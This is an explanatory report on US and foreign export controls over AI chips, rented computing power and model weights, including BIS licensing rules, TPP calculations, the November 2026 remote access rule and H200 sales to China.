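# How trade in AI chips, rented computing power and model access is overseen without an international supervisor

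## What is traded, and who can oversee it

Artificial intelligence (AI) compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. A company that wants this power can buy chips, rent time on someone else's, pay to use a model that another company runs, or obtain a copy of a model and run it itself. Many of these deals are private contracts between parties in different countries. No international organisation records them, inspects the equipment or rules on whether a sale was proper.

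National governments do part of that work, above all the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips. The main US agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These require sellers to get government permission, called a licence, before they send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Such a requirement is called an export control.

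In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) are therefore ordinary AI chips. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI".

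### Four things that companies sell

| What the buyer pays for | What crosses the border | Who has physical control afterwards | Can the seller cut the buyer off later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | The hardware | The buyer, or whoever buys it next | Only from repairs, updates and further sales |
| Rented computing power | Data and programs one way, results the other | The data centre operator | Yes, by closing the account |
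| Access to a hosted model | Questions one way, answers the other | The developer or cloud company that runs the model | Yes, by closing the account |
| A copy of model weights | A file | The buyer, and anyone who copies the file | No, short of a lawsuit |

A buyer with a server in its own building can run it for as long as the hardware works. Engineers have proposed chips that would stop computing unless their licence was renewed, but nobody sells AI chips with a version of this control that meets the standard a treaty would need. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) places enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature of 20 mechanisms. The paper cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

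*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes remote access as the use of chips in another company's data centre, normally by renting, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. BIS used to advise that the EAR did not cover this service, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. Companies from restricted countries could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not import. Some did so in Southeast Asia, according to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) from another law firm, A&O Shearman. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has restricted large arrangements of this kind.

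According to Ansari, cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic, among other things, for billing and fraud detection. But each company sees only its own machines, and a customer that one provider turns away can divide its work among several others. Closing an account also comes too late if the customer has already trained a model on the rented chips and downloaded it.

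Training an AI model produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, alter it and pass it on. A developer that sells only hosted access keeps the file and sends back answers, so it retains much more control, although it may not know who is behind an account and cannot recall an answer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. In that case there is no sale to license, and Part 734 of the EAR, which sets the regulations' scope, excludes published software and information. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for unpublished weights of the largest models, but BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026.

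The same chips can be involved in several of these trades. A data centre in Singapore might buy servers and rent them to a European developer, which then sells model access to a firm in China. WilmerHale reads the November rule as covering some such arrangements if the hardware seller knows about them. The seller may therefore have to ask who its buyer's customers sell to.

### The route of a chip

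Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a fabricator, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which forms the circuits on silicon wafers. A packaging company then mounts and tests the chips, and a server builder installs them in computers.

Much of this happens outside the United States, but US law can still apply. Items of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. Under BIS rules, so is a foreign-made chip if it is powerful enough to be on the control list and was made either with listed US technology or software or in a plant whose major equipment derives from them. The rule also has a destination test, which in April 2026 covered the whole world. BIS does enforce controls on foreign-made goods. In June 2026, according to BIS, the German company Robert Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for shipping foreign-made sensors and car software,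 worth some $72 million, to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence.

Fabrication and packaging are probably the best places to stop a chip, because so few companies can do the most advanced work. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip leaving a fabricator or packager is a controlled data-centre chip. The fabricator or packager can overcome this presumption in three ways, each of which depends on an approved or authorised designer or an approved packaging company (BIS, 2026). A front company with a chip design but no track record would have trouble meeting any of these conditions.

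The trade spreads across many more companies after the server builder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy directly from Nvidia and some from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Others go through one of a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex or Ingram Micro, which rarely sell to final customers and mostly supply a worldwide network of small resellers. Each company in the chain can refuse to sell to its own customers but knows much less about its customers' customers, and the chip's designer may never learn where a particular chip ended up.

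The US government also sees only part of the trade. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the details electronically. BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can read these filings, which are not public. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia needs no such filing because it never leaves a US port. BIS would have to learn of it from a licence application, a report its rules require, or an investigation.

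Once the server is running, the data centre operator can see the machine and the cloud customer's account. BIS can ask to visit, but it cannot see who is using the chips day to day. Under the November rule, it relies on sellers to find out what checks the data centre makes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects sellers to obtain and keep records of those checks, including whether companies from restricted countries own or control the data centre's customers.

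### The vocabulary of export control

Suppose a company in California sells 300 servers to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur and flies them through Singapore. BIS treats this as an export to Malaysia because that is the destination, regardless of the stop in Singapore. If the buyer sends 100 of the servers on to Jakarta, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the buyer sells another 100 to a firm in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

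The buyer keeps the last 100 servers where they are and begins to rent them to a Chinese company. This too can be an in-country transfer, even though the servers have not been moved or resold. In the November rule, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs its authorisation. Any of these steps may or may not require a licence, because an item can be subject to the EAR, and so within BIS's jurisdiction, without needing a licence for a given sale.

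The end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. BIS's *Part 772* excludes freight forwarders and other intermediaries from this definition, but the purchaser may qualify. The end use is what the end user does with the item, such as training a model or renting out capacity. A seller can identify the end user correctly and still be wrong about the end use, as when a genuine data centre company takes delivery and then serves a prohibited customer.

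A company can register a subsidiary almost anywhere, so US chip rules depend on who owns a firm as well as where it is based. A firm's ultimate parent is the company at the top of its chain of ownership. The rules treat a firm as a restricted-country company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations, which includes China). For example, a Singapore firm is in this category if it belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company owned by a group with its headquarters in Shenzhen, because its ultimate parent is in China.

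Much of a seller's liability depends on "knowledge", which in law includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. BIS allows this awareness to be inferred when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had knowledge that it meant to divert them, and that warning signs, or "red flags", oblige the seller to inquire. Foreign resellers are liable in their own right, because US controls still apply to the goods after export.

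Lawyers differ on how far the November rule extends this. National Law Review treats a foreign data centre's inability or refusal to supply enough information about its customers as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. WilmerHale goes further and treats it as presumptive knowledge of a violation. The exporter can clear a red flag by asking more questions, but under a presumption it would have to show that it did not know.

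### Measuring a chip's power

BIS needs a number to decide which chips its rules cover, and uses total processing performance (TPP). Mondaq (2025) reproduces the definition from the EAR:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic arithmetic of AI models. The industry counts each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size in bits of the larger of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, BIS adds up their results.

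Nvidia rates the H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second in its fastest server version. That published rate already counts each step as two operations, so MacTOPS is half of it, about 989.5:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives the same answer. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the H100 performs half as many operations, each on numbers twice as long. Nvidia also advertises an 8-bit rate twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS counts the rate for ordinary calculations.

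The top category on the control list begins at a TPP of 4,800 (lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area), and the H100 has more than three times that. Because TPP adds up across chips, BIS can also set limits for whole data centres. The November rule applies above 12 million, or about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a figure of about 750 H100s or H200s from the technology news site TechCrunch. If the 100 servers that stayed in Kuala Lumpur hold eight H100s each, their combined TPP is 12,665,600, which exceeds the limit.

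TPP measures only arithmetic speed. The H200 therefore has the same TPP as the H100, even though its larger, faster memory makes it better at running large models.

### Who does a supervisor's work today

A supervisory body for this trade would need to collect reports, inspect sites, judge whether a party has complied, and respond when it has not. For US-controlled chips, the US government does most of this, with considerable help from the sellers.

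Companies report to Washington through export filings, licence applications and, since November, monthly returns on some shipments to US-owned recipients in five countries that BIS considers prone to diversion. Reporting on how chips are used is weaker still. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them.

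BIS may also inspect a foreign buyer before granting a licence and verify afterwards that the goods arrived, but its officers work on another state's territory and act, as far as possible, within that state's laws. Private auditors could make some of these visits, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

BIS decides licensing and civil cases, and US courts decide criminal ones. Other governments apply their own export laws to the same sale, and complying with one country's law does not excuse breaking another's. Governments compare control lists in forums such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has no inspectors and no power to rule on a sale. Under this system, the United States judges a trade in which it has large commercial and strategic interests. In January 2026, for example, BIS began to consider H200 sales to China case by case, after President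 Trump announced he would allow them.

National authorities also respond to breaches. BIS can fine a foreign company without another government's consent. It can also put the company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell to it, and BIS will usually refuse to grant one. To put a foreign reseller on trial, the Justice Department must normally obtain an indictment and then persuade the country where the reseller lives to hand them over.

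## Deciding whether a chip sale needs a licence

Under US rules, an exporter of AI chips must establish five things before shipping: the chip's category, its destination, where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, what the buyer will do with the chips, and whether an exception applies. The exporter must check all five, even if the first answers suggest that no licence is needed. For example, chips can normally go to Germany without a licence, but not if the German buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen.

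### Classifying the chip

Each item on the US control list has a code, its Export Control Classification Number. AI chips come under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. Some servers already had another code, often because they encrypt data. They keep that code with ".z" added, and the AI chip controls apply to them too.

Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful data-centre chips, and 3A090.b covers weaker ones that are still suitable for training large AI systems, as Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023) explains. BIS drew this line in October 2023, when it also dropped a test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export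 Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), BIS wanted to stop customers from getting round the TPP limit by buying a larger number of smaller chips.

A chip belongs in paragraph .a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Paragraph .b covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is:

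15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

That puts it in paragraph .a on either test. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. Its 8-bit rate of 296 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside both paragraphs. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) points out that the November 2026 rule did not change these limits.

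### Checking the destination

BIS sorts countries into groups. D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send AI chips to a country in any of these groups, unless it is also in A:5 or A:6, which are for closer partners. In 2023, the countries affected included China, Russia and Iran, but also Jordan, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia. Membership can change. Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026, after the State Department stopped treating it as an embargoed destination (BIS, 2026).

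On 19 November 2026 BIS added a licence requirement for five countries outside these groups: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can designate more after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. When BIS reviews an application, it considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement (National Law Review). A government's weak export controls or poor coordination may therefore count against even a careful buyer.

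A large exemption applies when the end user or the ultimate consignee (the final recipient abroad) is a US company or has a US ultimate parent. The exporter then needs no licence under this requirement, but must report to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report names each party, its role and its parent companies, as well as the destination and any further end users. It also gives each product's code, name, stock number, TPP and quantity, and the date of each shipment. For example, a Microsoft data centre in Johor could receive its chips without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there would need one for the same order.

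BIS also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. According to Greenberg Traurig, possible responses include import restrictions, further licence requirements, a worse export control status for the country, and Entity List designations for the foreign firms involved.

The licence requirement for AI chips going to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is older than the November rule, although Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) presents it as one of that rule's new measures. It already applied when the UAE was in group D:4. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE to A:5, which would normally have ended the requirement. But according to the Federal Register abstract (BIS, 2026), the July rule gives licence-free access to advanced chips only to the UAE government and approved companies. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) confirms that the rule kept the requirement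 for everyone else. The approved recipients include certain US AI companies and two UAE-based ones, whose approval will expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts.

### Checking the buyer, the use and the exceptions

Since 17 November 2023, the headquarters test has covered sales "for an entity" that is a restricted-country company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads those words to include sales in which such a company is the direct or indirect purchaser, and sales to a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power. BIS says the words always had this meaning and advises companies in violation to disclose it themselves. A seller that checked only who owned the data centre may therefore have broken the rule in 2024 without realising it.

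The exporter must then ask what the chips are for. A sale can need a licence if the chips are for military or weapons use, or if the data centre will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The exporter must also check the parties' names against the Entity List.

Few licence exceptions remain. The November rule kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which is for companies that make chips and the equipment containing them. Some others are still available for the five newly listed countries in limited circumstances. No exceptions apply to the data-centre control unless BIS provides otherwise. Chips already in transit when BIS published the rule can still be delivered on the old terms, but only if they arrive within 30 days, by 19 December 2026.

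### How BIS reviews an application

BIS decides licence applications together with other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. A 1995 executive order gives them 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president. They start from a published review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade them to make an exception. Case-by-case review carries neither presumption, so the outcome depends on the particular buyer, chip and use.

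A&O Shearman describes most of the policies that apply after the November rule. The description of the policy for the five countries comes from National Law Review.

| Destination or buyer | Review policy |
|---|---|
| Countries in D:1 or D:4 but not D:5, such as Kazakhstan | Presumption of approval |
| The UAE, if the recipient is not an approved one | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Case by case |
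| China and Macau, for the H200 and similar or weaker chips | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Other sales to Macau, D:5 countries or companies based there | Presumption of denial |

BIS can require a licence even when the chip or buyer falls outside all the published categories. It does this by informing an individual company, in what exporters call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular items, customers or uses because BIS sees an unacceptable risk. The company must comply from then on.

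In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia in a letter of this kind that it needed a licence to send the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or connection speeds, to China and other D:5 countries. The H20's arithmetic was slow enough to fall outside 3A090, but its fast memory made it useful for running large models. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. In June 2026 BIS sent a letter to the AI developer Anthropic.

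A letter takes effect much faster than a new regulation, which is its main advantage. But it applies only to its recipient, so a rival with a similar chip may be free to keep selling until BIS sends it a letter too. Other companies may learn of the restriction only if the recipient discloses it.

### H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, applications to send high-performance AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a new design made only for China would not qualify.

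The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second, well within both limits. AMD's MI325X is also within both, but by a much smaller margin. AMD rates it at about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, and its bandwidth is about 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, so it remains subject to the presumption of denial.

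BIS also limits the volume. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau cannot exceed half the total that the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States between the product's launch and the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers, it could export up to 300,000 to China. Each product has its own cap, so Chinese buyers could also receive the MI325X. Because the cap depends on cumulative US sales, it stops growing once American customers move to newer chips.

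The exporter must certify that the US has enough supply. Sales to China must not delay any US order for the exporter's advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.

An independent laboratory then has to confirm the chips' performance before each shipment leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. This protects against exporters understating their chips' performance, but not against misuse in China.

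BIS depends mostly on the buyer to control who uses the chips. The application must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for keeping out prohibited remote users, such as military ones. It must also list any remote users connected with China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. A buyer that rents out the chips must agree not to give model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS gives permission. BIS reserves the right to confirm the exporter's certifications however it chooses, but it can inspect a data centre in China only as far as the Chinese government allows.

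President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the US government would take 25% of the sales. A 25% tariff on chips of this kind followed in January, alongside the licensing rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so Nvidia must first import the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, and can owe the tariff when the chips arrive.

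### The AI Diffusion Rule and a year of doubt

In its last days the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide distribution of AI chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January 2025, required a licence to send 3A090.a chips to any country and then relaxed this by tiers. Companies from 18 close allies could buy with few restrictions. Macau and the arms-embargoed countries remained under a presumption of denial. Most other countries received a quota of 790 million TPP each through 2027:

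790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the quota under an exception called Low Processing Performance. Larger operators could apply for advance approval of their data centres if they accepted security conditions and limits on where they built. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those willing to take such precautions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

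Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, but it left the text in place. The Diffusion Rule had changed the paragraph that covered the most powerful chips. As late as June 2026, that paragraph in eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026) still contained the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. The weaker 3A090.b chips had a separate paragraph that still named groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. An exporter could reasonably wonder which of the older controls, if any, still applied to the stronger chips.

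The doubt mattered most for Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS settled it on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the 2023 requirement for these companies had never stopped applying. Non-enforcement covered only sales that were not for restricted-country companies. BIS also added some relief for chips already in place. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that genuine data centre operators that otherwise complied with the regulations could keep using and servicing those chips, at least until further notice.

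The November rule finally deleted the tiers, the quotas and their exceptions, along with the control on model weights. For chips going anywhere other than countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the five new countries and the UAE, an exporter now needs a licence only if the buyer or the use requires one.

### Three sales of 1,000 chips

Suppose a US distributor has 1,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of 15,832,000, and three possible customers.

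A public university in Germany wants the 1,000 H200 chips for its own research. The H200 is a 3A090.a chip, but Germany is in group A:5, so the destination creates no licence requirement. The university has no parent company in a restricted country. It would exceed the data-centre limit only if it gave companies with such parents access to about 758 of the chips, which is hard to imagine. If the distributor finds no other warning signs, it can ship without a licence. The chips would remain under US jurisdiction, so the university would need permission to send any of them to a partner in Beijing.

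A Malaysian-owned cloud company wants the same chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Before 19 November the distributor could have shipped them without a licence, provided there were no concerns about the company's customers. Now it must apply, and BIS will review the application case by case. The company can support the application by showing who its customers are and who owns them, but it cannot change Malaysia's enforcement record. If the company's ultimate parent were American, the distributor could ship at once and report the sale in its next monthly return. Neither a licence for Malaysia nor the exemption would settle the separate question of whether the data centre planned to serve restricted-country companies.

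A firm in Singapore, owned by a group in Shenzhen, wants the chips for its own use. Singapore is one of the five countries, which would lead to case-by-case review, but the firm's Chinese parent triggers a presumption of denial. The stricter policy should apply.

This result looks odd beside the January rule, which opened case-by-case review to buyers located in China but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned firms elsewhere. Under that rule, the Shenzhen parent could apply for 1,000 H200s at home and get a review on the merits, while its Singapore subsidiary could expect a refusal. A&O Shearman, however, describe the policy after November as also allowing case-by-case review for companies headquartered in China, and do not mention where the buyer is. An exporter facing this sale would be wise to ask BIS before relying on either reading.

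### Licences from other governments

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required its own permit for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance US AI chips. Its trade ministry used a catch-all provision in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before such goods move if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse them.

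The cloud company near Kuala Lumpur would not need this permit to receive its 1,000 chips or to rent them to a customer in China, because the chips would stay in Malaysia. The permit is aimed at smugglers who move chips through Malaysia to other countries, and it provides little information about chips that remain. This may change, because Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

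Taiwan relies more on lists of goods and companies. Exporters there need a permit for items on its list of strategic high-tech commodities, and the government keeps a second list of foreign companies that require particular caution. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the second list, so Taiwanese companies now need government approval to send them controlled goods. Because Taiwanese factories make most of the leading AI chips, this gives Taipei some control over exports that Washington can restrict only through its rules on foreign-made goods.

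The European Union (EU) combines a common list of controlled goods with national decisions. An exporter in Germany, for example, applies to the German authorities. If another member state has refused an essentially identical sale, the authorities must consult it before they approve. They can still disagree with it, so two EU countries may reach different decisions on the same evidence. Most listed goods can move between member states without an EU licence, so the German university could lend its servers to a French one with far fewer formalities than sending them to Brazil would involve.

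Malaysia, Taiwan and the EU mainly regulate goods as they leave or pass through their territory, while US controls still apply to chips once they are abroad.

### Security, lost sales and Chinese substitutes

The security argument for licensing depends on scarcity. If Chinese companies cannot make or buy enough good chips, each refusal leaves them with less computing power to train models, including those with military uses. Some evidence of this comes from China. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Licensing also lets officials review a sale while they can still stop it.

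A licence requirement restrains only companies that apply for a licence or fear the consequences of not applying. By issuing the November rule, regulators in effect acknowledged that companies had rented the use of chips they could not import.

Sellers have lost revenue. Nvidia said it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20 orders in the quarter ending in April 2025, after the letter from Washington. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, later said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. These figures overstate the lasting cost, because a company that sells everything its factories can produce will often find another buyer for that capacity. That was harder with the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China.

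BIS probably understates how much work compliance takes. It expects the January rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year and uses a standard estimate of 29.7 minutes for each. Half an hour might be enough to fill in the form, but it would not be enough to provide the supply data, a laboratory's tests and an account of a Chinese customer's security.

Supporters of selling more chips to China argue that refusing licences pushes Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers, who use the income to improve. Kessler made a version of this argument for selling the H200, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (quoted by BIS). The argument is plausible, since a developer writing software for Huawei's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia.

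Experience with the H20 suggests that this argument is only partly right. In the summer of 2025 Washington agreed to license the chip again, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia told investors that November that the large orders it had hoped for had not come, and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips, and it can keep foreign products out even when Washington allows their export. Refusals probably do increase demand for Chinese chips, but their supply also depends on manufacturing equipment, which the United States restricts separately.

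The January compromise is therefore easier to defend for a chip that China can nearly match than for one well ahead of anything made there. The H200 is powerful enough that officials who license its sale accept a definite gain for Chinese developers now in return for an uncertain effect on which supplier those developers choose later.

The five-country requirement raises the same problem with non-Chinese buyers. A Malaysian cloud company facing a long review can wait, rent capacity from an exempt American competitor, or ask Huawei for a quote.

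## Licensing rented computing power

### Why renting needed no licence

BIS advised in a 2009 opinion that renting out computing power was a service, with nothing shipped to the customer. Cloud companies based their compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

The advice made sense for a law about shipments, but it worked badly for AI chips. A developer wants the trained model and has no particular need for the chip itself. It can download the model from a data centre in Johor as easily as from one in Shenzhen.

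In the October 2023 rule that tightened its chip controls, BIS wrote that China might use rented infrastructure to undermine them, and that the agency "continues to evaluate" how to respond, as Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) recounts. The AI Diffusion Rule later addressed rentals indirectly, by controlling the weights of the largest models and presuming that certain rentals would end in an unlicensed export of those weights, but BIS never enforced it.

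Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that sold computing power to China, but adds that smugglers probably took some of the chips too.

### What the new control covers

BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

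The central provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, still regulates rented computing power by controlling the hardware. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule covers data centres in any foreign country, and BIS decides each application case by case.

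The control does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company can therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24, but an operator in Portugal would need a licence to offer it 1,000. The customer gets the same computing power in either place, but US authorities can reach a provider in Texas far more easily, which may explain the difference.

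Section 744.24 also applies to American-owned operators abroad. Microsoft's data centre in Johor, for example, can receive chips without the new licence for Malaysia, but it is not exempt from the section if it rents too many of them to companies from restricted countries.

Under the de minimis rules, the EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled US content. Holland & Knight explain that a company cannot rely on those rules for chips built into a foreign product if it has reason to know, at any point in the chain, that the finished product will serve a prohibited use.

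### Linked sites and indirect customers

BIS adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading the customer's chips over several buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites that share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a unified whole. A network connection is enough to link them. If an operator gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Lisbon and 400 in Madrid, and runs the two sites as one pool, the customer has access to 12,665,600 TPP, which puts the operator over the limit.

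Lawyers differ in how they describe counting computing power when a site has several customers. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that restricted-country companies receive at a site, which suggests a single total. Katten advises operators to track the computing power they allocate to each customer group. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s, or about 6.3 million TPP, they exceed the limit together but not individually. Operators are safer assuming that the limit applies to the total, because the rule refers to access by "companies" in the plural.

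The limit applies to each operator separately, so a Chinese developer could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies without any of them exceeding 12 million TPP. The developer would struggle to train one large model this way, because training needs fast connections between chips. If it connected the sites, they might count as linked. But it could easily run ten separate experiments, or serve a finished model to users from all ten sites.

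The control also covers indirect access. It applies to computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a restricted-country company, and BIS interprets "for" broadly in the preamble (the explanation published with the rule). According to Holland & Knight, this includes computing power provided to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted-country company, helps train them, or supplies models to such a company.

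Supplying models is the hardest of these to apply. If a French developer trains a model on 5,000 H100s and one of its thousand business customers is Chinese, it does supply a model to a company from a restricted country, but it would be odd to say that all 5,000 chips were used for that one customer. In this case, a chip seller would have to ask BIS or treat the whole cluster as suspect.

### How much computing the limit allows

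The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit falls between 757 chips and 758:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

Newer chips reach it sooner. National Law Review calculated the equivalents for other products, from which it follows how many an operator can provide without crossing the line:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each unit | Most units within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
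| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3 |

The B300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. At 16 bits, Nvidia rates the B300 about the same as the B200. A customer with 222 B300s therefore has roughly a third less training power than one with 333 B200s, although both sets of chips have the same total TPP.

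To see what the limit means for training, suppose a customer uses 757 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their peak rate:

757 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10²⁶ training operations, about 43 times as many as the customer's 757 chips could perform in 90 days. The customer would need more than ten years to reach that threshold with those chips, or about 32,500 chips to reach it in 90 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the speed, but the customer would still need about five years with 757 chips.

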